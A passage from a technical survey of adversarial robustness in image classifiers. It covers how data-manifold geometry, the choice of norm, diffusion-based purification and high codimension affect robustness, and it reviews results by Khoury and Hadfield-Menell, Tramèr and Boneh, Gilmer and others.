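The figure is also a poor guide to an adversary's chances when the codimension is high. In 502 dimensions, let ℓ be the length of the part of a point that lies outside the plane of the circles. In the overlap, ℓ is at most √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.12, but elsewhere in the neighbourhood it can be as large as 1.5. Nearly all the volume has ℓ close to the maximum, so the overlap makes up less than 10⁻⁶² of the volume. The best accuracy by volume is then indistinguishable from 100%, but robust accuracy is still limited to 50%, because the overlap still contains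 the midpoints at radius 2.

### Classes that overlap from the start

If two classes share inputs, the distance between them is zero, R is zero, and no classifier is robust for any positive ε. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) examines how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary between two classes whose probability densities may overlap everywhere. It compares the Bayes optimal classifier with a classifier that minimises the probability of an error somewhere in the ball of radius ε around a random input. The second classifier can divide the input space in any way, so it is an idealised result of adversarial training rather than a particular network.

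For each classifier, they consider the region it assigns to the second class. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that neither region extends more than a certain distance beyond the other:

- at most C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners but no cusps;
- at most Cε if the boundary is smooth, in the sense that its perpendicular direction turns at a bounded rate (for the ℓ2 norm).

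C stands for a constant that does not depend on ε and may differ between the two cases.

Two examples suggest why the rates differ. For small ε, adversarial training roughly amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of ε times the length of the boundary. Rounding the tip of a right-angled corner with radius r reduces this penalty in proportion to εr. It also adds ordinary error proportional to r³, because the affected area grows as r² and the difference between the class densities there grows as r. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. For a disc of radius 1, trimming a rim of width s reduces the penalty by about 2πεs and adds about πs² of ordinary error, so the best width is about ε. Morris and colleagues present these calculations as heuristic evidence that no better rates are possible.

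An earlier bound by two of the three authors was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, that factor is 0.997, which makes the bound almost useless, while √ε is 0.32. The new rates don't get worse as the dimension grows, but the constants do, and in the smooth case C is proportional to d. The theorem doesn't include numerical values for the constants, so it can't be used to calculate how far the boundary moves for a given image data set. For finite samples, the proof requires on the order of ε^(−cd) training points, with c between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constants, this is at least 10¹⁵ points for ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

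Morris and colleagues also assume that the combined density of the two classes is positive throughout the region they study. This rules out the manifold model, because data confined to a lower-dimensional manifold have no density in the surrounding space. Their theorem therefore covers a different case from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's, in which the classes are thin and separate. It shows that a small ε need not distort the boundary much, even where perfect robustness is impossible.

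### What the Federer reach adds

If ε is below the Federer reach, projecting inputs onto the manifold M before classifying them makes an accurate classifier robust. *Flat Delaunay Complexes for Homeomorphic Manifold Reconstruction* (2022) explains that every point x whose distance to M is less than the Federer reach has exactly one nearest point π(x) on M. If a classifier f is right on all of M, the new classifier returns f(π(x)). When x lies within ε of M_i, π(x) lies on M_i, because any ε below the Federer reach is also below R, and so f gives π(x) the label i. The new classifier is therefore right on all of M^ε.

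Correctness alone requires only ε < R. When ε is between the Federer reach and R, some points in the neighbourhood have several nearest points on M, but these all belong to the same class, so any choice gives the right label. However, the map to the nearest point is no longer continuous. For the inner circle of radius 0.2, the points (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart, but their nearest points, (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), are 0.4 apart.

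*Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) quotes a bound of Federer's on how much the projection can stretch distances. If M has reach r, then for any two points x and x′ within distance h < r of M,

‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ r/(r − h) · ‖x − x′‖.

For the circle of radius 0.2, projection can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2 at h = 0.1 and 20 at h = 0.19. The bound is exact for points inside the circle at radius 0.1, because projecting them outwards doubles the distances between them. The Federer reach therefore determines where the projection is unique and stable, which matters when approximating it.

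The argument requires f to be right everywhere on M, because a mistake at a point p becomes a mistake at every point that projects to p. It also requires the projection to be exact, and nobody knows M for photographs.

### When the projection is learned

Purification defences replace π with a learned approximation. A common choice is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to move a perturbed image back towards the set of natural images.

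In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 8/255 per pixel and then purified them. Purification increased the ℓ2 distance to the originals from 1.077 to 3.641. Two other versions of the procedure, with less randomness, increased it to 3.078 and 2.810.

This is more than an exact projection could do. If x is on M and x′ is a perturbed version of it, the nearest point to x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so by the triangle inequality

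‖π(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖π(x′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2‖x′ − x‖.

In the first experiment, projection onto any set that contains the original photographs would therefore have left the images within about 2.15 of those photographs. The increase means that the guarantee for exact projection doesn't apply, though the defence can still work, since the purified image only has to belong to the right class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purification rarely restores the original image and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

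Much of the movement comes from the noise that the defence adds. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with fresh noise, the results scattered about 3.28 from their centre. With the noise held fixed, the purifier acted more like a projection, shrinking a cloud of perturbed images from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241. The smaller cloud is centred on the purified version of the original image rather than on the original itself. Stronger shrinkage went with higher robust accuracy. When they increased the amount of noise in the main procedure, the fraction of a small random perturbation that remained after purification fell from 0.552 to 0.201, and robust accuracy with fixed noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

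The random noise also makes the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker prepares a perturbation against one draw of the noise, but the defence usually runs with a different draw, and the best perturbations for different draws point in almost unrelated directions. Under a standard attack on CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of 71.9% with fresh noise and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, the figures were 63.7% and 29.5%.

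An attacker who knows the noise in advance is stronger than most real attackers. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked the average of the defence's answers over many random runs, without assuming this knowledge. Earlier attacks had often approximated the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error, because calculating it exactly through all the purification steps took too much memory. Du and colleagues stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest when needed. The inventors of one diffusion defence had reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Averaging 50 purifications of each image, Du and colleagues found 42.75%, with 93.33% accuracy on unperturbed images.

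The two evaluations disagree about how much protection remains, mainly because they assume different attackers, but both find a large gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. A purifier and a classifier together form one larger classifier, which must be correct on all of M^ε. If the purifier projects exactly onto M, it is enough for the ordinary classifier to be correct on M. But a learned purifier may send an image to a point that the ordinary classifier gets wrong, and an attacker can search for such images.

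### Which theorem needs which reach

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use R in most of their results and the Federer reach in only one.

| Result | What it concerns | Distance in its condition or bound |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 10 | whether a robust boundary exists | R |
| Theorem 3 | how dense the training sample must be | R |
| Theorem 4 | sample sizes of two learners on flat sheets | R |
| Theorem 5 | how much of M^ε lies near training points | Federer reach |
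| Theorem 7 | how many linear pieces a network needs | R |
| Theorem 11 | training points that lie slightly off M | R |
| Theorem 12 | how close a nearest neighbour boundary is to Λ | R |

Theorem 1 compares norms using the ℓ2 distance from M to the decision axis of the maximum norm. This distance differs from both reaches. Theorems 6 and 9 do not use a reach.

Theorem 5 is the exception because it needs a lower bound on the volume of M^ε. The proof places a ball of radius ε, perpendicular to M, at every point of M and adds up the volumes. These balls don't overlap when ε is below the Federer reach, but they can when ε is larger, even if all other classes are far away. Suppose a single class consists of two parallel line segments in the plane, each 100 long and 0.1 apart. Its Federer reach is 0.05. With ε = 1, the sum is 200 units of length times a width of 2, or 400. The neighbourhood is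 actually a single strip about 2.1 wide, with an area of roughly 213 including its rounded ends, so the bound fails however large R is.

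## Why the choice of norm changes the answer

The neighbourhood M^ε, the decision axis and R all depend on the norm. Λ₂ and Λ∞ are the decision axes in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and R₂ and R∞ are their distances from M, each measured in the corresponding norm. For PLANES, both distances are 1. For CIRCLES, R₂ is 1, but the closest points on the two circles in the ℓ∞ norm lie on a diagonal, at about (0.71, 0.71) and (2.12, 2.12). They are 1.41 apart in that norm, so R∞ is only 0.71.

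The neighbourhoods differ much more in high dimensions, where small changes to many coordinates add up in the ℓ2 norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm. For PLANES in 502 dimensions with ε = 0.5, a sheet's ℓ∞ neighbourhood contains points at an ℓ2 distance of about 11.2 from the sheet. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) concludes that no norm is right for every application. The choice would matter less if one classifier could be optimal in every norm.

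### A cube between two spheres

Theorem 1 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concerns two concentric spheres with radii r₁ < r₂ in d dimensions. These spheres have codimension 1, unlike the circles in CIRCLES. Λ₂ is the sphere halfway between them, with radius (r₁ + r₂)/2.

To find a point of Λ∞, place a cube, which is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, on the north pole (0, …, 0, r₁) of the inner sphere. If its half-side is Δ, its centre is (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ). The bottom face touches the inner sphere only at the pole. Now let the cube grow, keeping its bottom face on the pole. Its top corners, such as (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ), are farthest from the centre of the spheres, so they reach the outer sphere first. When they do,

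(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²,

and solving for Δ gives

Δ = (−2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²))) / (d + 3).

The centre of the cube is then at ℓ∞ distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on Λ∞. It is also directly above the pole, so its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere is Δ too. With radii 1 and 3, Δ is 0.87 in three dimensions, 0.26 in 100 and 0.10 in 784, while R₂ stays at 1. An adversary using ℓ2 perturbations can therefore cross Λ∞ from the pole with a step whose length shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

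Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on such spheres using a method designed for ℓ∞ robustness, and found that ℓ2 robustness fell as the dimension rose. They prove that Λ∞ approaches the inner sphere at the 2d poles, but they don't prove their broader claim that most of Λ∞ does. In the direction (1, …, 1), both axes are at radius 2 in every dimension. The theorem therefore bounds the worst case but doesn't show how many points are as exposed as the poles.

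### The halfway sphere is optimal in both norms

From this example, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms". They measure a boundary's robustness by the shortest perturbation that reaches it from any point of M. By that measure, the spheres do not support the conclusion.

A vector with d entries has an ℓ∞ norm of at least its ℓ2 norm divided by √d, with equality when all entries have the same size. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between the spheres is therefore (r₂ − r₁)/√d, along a diagonal. Since R is half the distance between the classes, no boundary can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations larger than

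R∞ = (r₂ − r₁)/(2√d).

Λ₂ achieves this because every perturbation that reaches it has an ℓ2 norm of at least (r₂ − r₁)/2, and so an ℓ∞ norm of at least (r₂ − r₁)/(2√d). With radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, Λ₂ has the best possible worst-case radius in both norms, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Replacing it with Λ∞ reduces the worst-case ℓ2 radius to at most 0.26 and does not improve the ℓ∞ one.

The trade-off appears only when we compare individual points. In 100 dimensions, the pole (0, …, 0, 1) is at ℓ∞ distance 0.273 from the outer sphere, and the closest point there is (0.273, …, 0.273, 1.273). The two boundaries divide this gap differently:

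| Starting point | ℓ∞ distance to Λ₂ | ℓ∞ distance to Λ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Pole of the inner sphere | 0.163 | 0.137 |
| Closest point on the outer sphere | 0.110 | 0.137 |

Λ∞ always leaves a point a margin of at least half its ℓ∞ distance to the other class. Compared with Λ∞, Λ₂ leaves a larger margin at the pole but a smaller one at the outer point.

### Two points that force a choice

The general claim is still true, and two classes with a single point each are enough to prove it. Put the first class at (0, 0) and the second at (0.9, 0.436). Their ℓ2 distance is 1 and their ℓ∞ distance is 0.9, so R₂ = 0.5 and R∞ = 0.45. Some boundary achieves each of these radii. A boundary that achieved both would have to put the point (0.43, 0.43) in two classes:

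- Its ℓ∞ distance from the first class is 0.43, which is less than 0.45, so it needs the first label.
- Its ℓ2 distance from the second class is about 0.47, which is less than 0.5, so it needs the second label.

The loss here is small. A classifier with the full ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can still have an ℓ∞ radius of 0.40.

It can be much larger in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, with the first class still at the origin and the second at (1, 0.5, …, 0.5), R∞ is 0.5 and R₂ is about 2.54. A classifier with the full ℓ∞ radius must give the first label to every point inside the cube with half-side 0.5 around the origin. That includes points just inside the corner (0.5, …, 0.5), which are barely more than 0.5 from the second class in the ℓ2 norm because only the first coordinate differs much. The classifier's ℓ2 radius is therefore at most 0.5, about a fifth of R₂.

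Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the two axes to differ wherever a two-dimensional cross-section of the data is curved. Curvature is not necessary, because the axes can also differ when each class is a single point. In these examples, whether they differ depends on the direction from one class to the other. In PLANES this direction is parallel to a coordinate axis, and the flat boundary halfway between the sheets is optimal in both norms. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves a similar result for a statistical model in which the best ℓ2-robust classifiers have a flat boundary perpendicular to one coordinate axis. An ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius extend equally far towards such a boundary, so the same classifiers also minimise the ℓ∞ error.

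Whether robustness in the two norms conflicts also depends on the perturbation budgets. A classifier can withstand both ℓ2 perturbations up to ε₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations up to ε∞ exactly when the combined neighbourhoods of different classes do not overlap. If the classes are compact and disjoint, this always holds for small enough budgets.

### Two limits of the theory

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state several results for every p > 0, where the ℓp size of a vector is (Σ|x_i|^p)^(1/p). For p < 1 this is not a norm, because the triangle inequality fails. With p = ½, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are (1 + 1)² = 4 apart, but (1, 0) is at distance 1 from each. If each point is a class, the decision axis therefore comes within 1 of both classes, although half the distance between them is 2. The results on class separation still hold, since they require only that distances vary continuously. The proof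 of Theorem 3, on how dense a training sample must be, uses the triangle inequality, so it is valid only for p ≥ 1.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the decision axis can also be too thick to serve as a boundary. For single-point classes at (0, 0) and (2, 0), every point at height 4 with a first coordinate between −2 and 4 is at ℓ∞ distance 4 from both classes. Λ∞ consists of a short vertical segment between the classes and two wedges that open above and below it. Every point in the wedges is at least R∞ = 1 from both classes, so a classifier can divide the wedges in any way without losing robustness, and the most robust boundary is not unique.

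### The evidence from 2018

For real images, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell relied on measurements from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). Schott and colleagues attacked two models of their own and the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. One of their models, ABS, learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit whose generator best accounts for the input. The other, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table gives robust accuracy. Its last column allows arbitrary changes to at most 12 pixels (an "ℓ0" limit).

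| Model | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Schott and colleagues said that Mądry and colleagues' network overfits the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagreed, arguing that the network had learned the ℓ∞-robust boundary it was trained for and that Theorem 1 explains why such a boundary should be weak in ℓ2. They saw the same trade-off in the two ABS models.

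The unequal budgets complicate the comparison. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* suggests matching norms by comparing balls of equal volume. For 784 pixels, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 has the same volume as an ℓ2 ball of radius about 4.1, far larger than the ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The drop from 80% to 8% for ABS may therefore be due in large part to the larger ℓ∞ budget. By the same measure, the drop from 88% to 35% is more striking, because it occurs under the smaller ℓ2 budget.

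Nobody computed the decision axes of the digits, so Theorem 1 shows only that such a drop is possible. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a more specific cause in a network of the same design. After training, pixel values below a certain threshold had no effect on its first layer. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ adversary cannot raise any of them past that threshold. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5, however, can raise nine of them by 0.5 each. This explanation depends on the black backgrounds of MNIST, not on the curvature of the classes.

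Other work examined whether attacks in different norms use the same perturbations. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) bases its argument on the share of the ℓ2 ball's volume that lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, since an ℓ∞ guarantee covers only that part. But volume is a poor guide to an adversary's chances, and *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) gives more direct evidence by reporting where the perturbations found by attacks lie. In four test settings, no perturbation from an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, was inside the ℓ∞ ball, and none from an ℓ∞ attack was inside the ℓ1 ball. How far an ℓ∞ defence covers ℓ2 attacks varied greatly with the setting, as the share of ℓ2 perturbations inside the ℓ∞ ball was 100% in two settings, 16% in another and 0.3% in the last.

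### Training for several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness in two norms at once can be impossible even when each is achievable separately. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature equals the label with high probability, and d weak features each have a mean of η times the label, where η is proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2η can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean. An ℓ1 adversary with budget 2 can flip the strong feature.

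Inputs from the +1 class after the ℓ∞ attack then have the same distribution as inputs from the −1 class after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, the strong feature usually indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. Any answer that is right for one class is wrong for the other, as with the point (0.43, 0.43). Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so it does no better than one that always gives the same answer.

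Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on the worst perturbation from several norms. On CIFAR-10, separate networks reached 71.0% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. The best joint network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of test images, about 5 points below the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off. It was 100% accurate on the training data, so the loss seems to come more from generalisation than from conflicting labels around the training points. On MNIST, a network trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together reached only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The learned thresholds cause this masking because small changes to a black pixel have no effect, so the gradient there is zero.

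Current methods still leave most images vulnerable on harder data. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, trained one network for ℓ1 and another for ℓ∞, and then found a curve of parameter settings between them along which networks remain fairly robust. Their final network combines parts of several networks from this curve and chooses among those parts for each input. They compared it with MSD, which trains one network on the strongest of several attacks, and ERMC, which also uses such a curve. The results are for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes:

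| Method | No attack | ℓ1 up to 12 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.7% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% |

The union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks, was 2.37 percentage points higher than with the better of the two older methods. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm, so it is at most 19.7%. On ImageNet-100, the gain was 2.13 points.

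Training against several norms also takes more computation, since Tramèr and Boneh's method runs every attack on every training image. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) avoids this by picking one norm for each small batch of images. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 for one common network design. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) nevertheless describes the gains from existing approaches to diverse attacks as limited.

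Published union figures are not always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies. A classifier with 60% accuracy under attacks in one norm and 40% in the other would score 50% on that measure, although at most 40% of images withstand both attacks.

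## Why a classifier can be right on the manifold and wrong beside it

Even when ε is small enough for a robust classifier to exist, ordinary training often produces a classifier that is correct at every point of M but makes errors a short distance away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute this largely to codimension. Training data carry no information about directions in which they never vary, so fitting the data does not make a classifier accurate along those directions. The higher the codimension, the more such directions there are.

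### Silent coordinates in PLANES

The effect already appears in a linear classifier, which computes a score

g(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b

and assigns x to the second class if the score is positive and to the first if it is negative. Take PLANES in 503 dimensions. Every training point has zeros in coordinates 3 to 502, so these 500 coordinates are silent.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For a training point x with label y = ±1 and a loss of the form L(y·g(x)), the derivative with respect to w_j is

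L′(y·g(x)) · y · x_j.

This is zero whenever x_j is zero. The weights on the silent coordinates therefore keep their random initial values, however long training lasts.

Suppose training arrives at w_d = 1, b = −1 and w_1 = w_2 = 0. If the silent weights are zero, the boundary is the set where x_d = 1, at distance 1 from both sheets. Now suppose that each silent weight started at 0.1 or −0.1. The score is still −1 everywhere on the first sheet and 1 everywhere on the second, so the classifier makes no mistake on M. But the ℓ2 distance from x to a flat boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖₂, and

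‖w‖₂ = √(1 + 500 × 0.1²) = √6,

so the distance has fallen from 1 to 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. The shortest perturbation changes x_d by 1/6 and each silent coordinate by only 1/60. In the ℓ∞ norm, where the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖₂, the distance falls from 1 to 1/51, or about 0.02.

Random noise has little effect on the score. A random step of length 1 typically changes it by about √6/√503 ≈ 0.11, and an error requires a change of 1.

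The ℓ2 distance depends on both the number of silent coordinates and the size of their weights. With m silent weights of size σ, it is 1/√(1 + mσ²). If σ stays at 0.1, the distance drops to 0.10 for m = 10,000. But many initialisation schemes make σ about 1/√d, which keeps mσ² below 1 and the distance above 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in this example. Longer training also helps. If w_d grows to 10 and b to −10 while m = 500 silent weights stay at 0.1, the distance rises to 10/√105 ≈ 0.98.

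### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks of the form

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x),

where the sum runs over m hidden units and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training changes only the vectors w_i, whose entries start with variance 1/d, and leaves the output weights u_i at ±1/√m. The data lie in a linear subspace P, with ℓ independent directions perpendicular to it. Each training step adds a combination of training points to w_i, so the part of w_i perpendicular to P never changes.

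Their first theorem concerns the gradient of N, which measures how steeply the output changes near x. If k hidden units are active at a point x of P (their input w_i·x is not negative), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

With half the units active and ℓ close to d, this is about 0.5 in any dimension. A steep gradient at x doesn't prove that an error is nearby, because the slope can change along the way. Their second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation z, perpendicular to P, that reverses the sign of N(x) with high probability and satisfies

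‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

Here k′ is the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x). The direction of z is the same for every input, up to sign.

The constants are large. If k′ is a quarter of m, the bound is about 45 times |N(x)|, while an MNIST-sized input with entries of size 1 has length 28. The proof also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for 100 hidden units means about 64,000 perpendicular directions. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem shows that the mechanism also operates in nonlinear networks, but it doesn't predict how vulnerable a network of ordinary proportions will be.

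They propose two remedies. The first is to reduce the initial standard deviation of the weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2), which limits the perpendicular gradient to 1/√d with high probability. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks the otherwise frozen components by a constant factor at every step. In the PLANES example, a factor of 0.999 per step reduces the silent weights from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 2,300 steps. If the useful weights stay the same, the distance to the boundary rises from 0.41 to 0.98.

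Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights as a remedy in three-layer networks, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. The distance to the nearest error they could find increased for perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace and for unrestricted ones, but hardly changed for perturbations within the subspace.

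### When the extra coordinates are not quite silent

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that frozen weights matter only because training stops early. If training continues indefinitely, the weights that fit the data grow without limit and the frozen ones become negligible by comparison, as happened when w_d grew to 10. They accept that real training is finite, but they look for a cause of adversarial vulnerability that would persist however long training continued.

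Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters of dimension d in a space of dimension D, with each cluster shifted by a small random amount in all D dimensions. The shifts make the extra coordinates differ slightly between clusters, and a network can use those differences. They prove that, for fully trained two-layer networks, the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks as D − d grows, and that it shrinks towards zero in the ℓ∞ norm.

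A variant of PLANES with the second sheet shifted by 0.1 along each of the 500 silent coordinates illustrates the ℓ∞ result. The sheets are now √(4 + 5) = 3 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and the flat boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin is 1.5 from each sheet, farther than before. But this boundary relies on small differences in all 500 coordinates, and an ℓ∞ adversary can change all of those coordinates at once. Its ℓ∞ distance from each sheet is 4.5/52 ≈ 0.09, whereas the boundary x_d = 1 is still at ℓ∞ distance 1. Neither longer training nor smaller initial weights would change the maximum-margin boundary.

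Haldar and colleagues conclude that needlessly high image resolution makes classifiers more vulnerable. This follows in their model because every added dimension separates the clusters a little, but it does not follow for coordinates that are exactly constant, whose effect depends on initialisation and training length.

### The CIRCLES experiment

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension by raising d in CIRCLES. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units only on unperturbed points. They say such a network can easily represent a nearly perfect robust boundary, so any failure should not be due to the network being too small.

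Averaged over 20 retrainings, the networks' robustness to each of two ℓ2-limited attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The other, the basic iterative method, takes up to 30 smaller steps. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam gave the same trend with less variation between runs.

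Frozen weights may explain only part of this trend. The bound of Melamed and colleagues depends on codimension through the ratio ℓ/d. For CIRCLES, this ratio rises from 9/11 at codimension 10 to 499/501 at codimension 500, which changes the bound by about 10%. If the initial weights had the usual scale, a decline that continues far beyond codimension 10 must have another cause as well.

A nearest neighbour classifier, by contrast, correctly labelled essentially all the adversarial examples made to fool the networks, at every codimension. Moving a point along a coordinate that is constant across the training data adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. High codimension therefore creates directions in which the data don't determine the classifier's labels, but whether errors occur there depends on the learning algorithm.

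### Do adversarial perturbations point off the manifold?

If this account is right, adversarial perturbations should point away from the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between each fast-gradient perturbation on CIRCLES and the normal space, meaning the directions perpendicular to the circle at the starting point. Nearly all the perturbations were within 20° of the normal space, and most were within 10°.

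A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to a curve, so these percentages need a baseline. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random unit vector is within 10° of the normal space, which happens when its component along the circle is smaller than sin 10° ≈ 0.17 in magnitude.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
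|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

In codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations are much closer to the normal space than random directions are. In codimension 100 the difference is small, and in codimension 500 the perturbations are farther from the normal space than random directions are. The high-codimension results are therefore no evidence that attacks favour directions off the manifold.

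The result in codimension 1 is clear, but it doesn't involve silent coordinates, because CIRCLES has none in the plane. The only normal direction there is radial, towards or away from the other class. A better test of the codimension argument would measure how much of each perturbation lies in the silent coordinates. For the linear classifier on PLANES with silent weights of 0.1, those coordinates account for five sixths of the squared length of the shortest perturbation.

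### Errors on the manifold itself

Codimension cannot explain errors that lie on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found such errors with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, each of codimension 1. The errors were in a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, that had classified 20 million new points without a mistake.

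The search for errors started from a random point on a sphere and took small steps that increased the loss, returning to the sphere after each step. The true label stayed the same along this path because the radius alone determines the class. The search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although the codimension was still 1.

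A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors nearby. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which in suitable coordinates has the equation

α_1z_1² + … + α_500z_500² = 1.

The network is right everywhere if every α_i is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the α_i were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate far too low to observe. A random point has small components along all 500 axes, so the α_i that are too high and those that are too low average out. But a point on the inner sphere that lies along a single axis with α_i above 1 is misclassified.

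They also prove a limit that applies to every classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap containing only 1% of the surface comes near most points. Any other arrangement of the same errors brings them closer still on average. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

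Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres were under-sampled, whereas CIRCLES has errors beside the manifold even when the manifold is densely sampled and perfectly classified. This is accurate, but nobody could have sampled the spheres densely. A ball of radius 0.5 around a training point covers less than 0.49^499 of the inner sphere, so covering all of it would take more than 10^150 points. The two experiments therefore isolate different causes of error, since the spheres have too many dimensions to sample densely, while the data manifold in CIRCLES has only one dimension but many directions leading off it.

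Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains about 1% of MNIST digits and whose average ℓ2 distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A low error rate on digits does not force errors to be that close, so Gilmer and colleagues did not find that their limit explains the errors on MNIST. Other causes, including codimension, may contribute.

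*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (Haldar et al., 2024) credits Stutz and colleagues with introducing the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples in 2019, and uses it to separate attacks that a person would notice from those that a person would not. Haldar and colleagues expect on-manifold attacks to be noticeable because a well-trained boundary should match human judgement wherever there are data. The spheres are an exception, because searching along them finds errors without approaching the true boundary between the classes.

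### The dimpled manifold model

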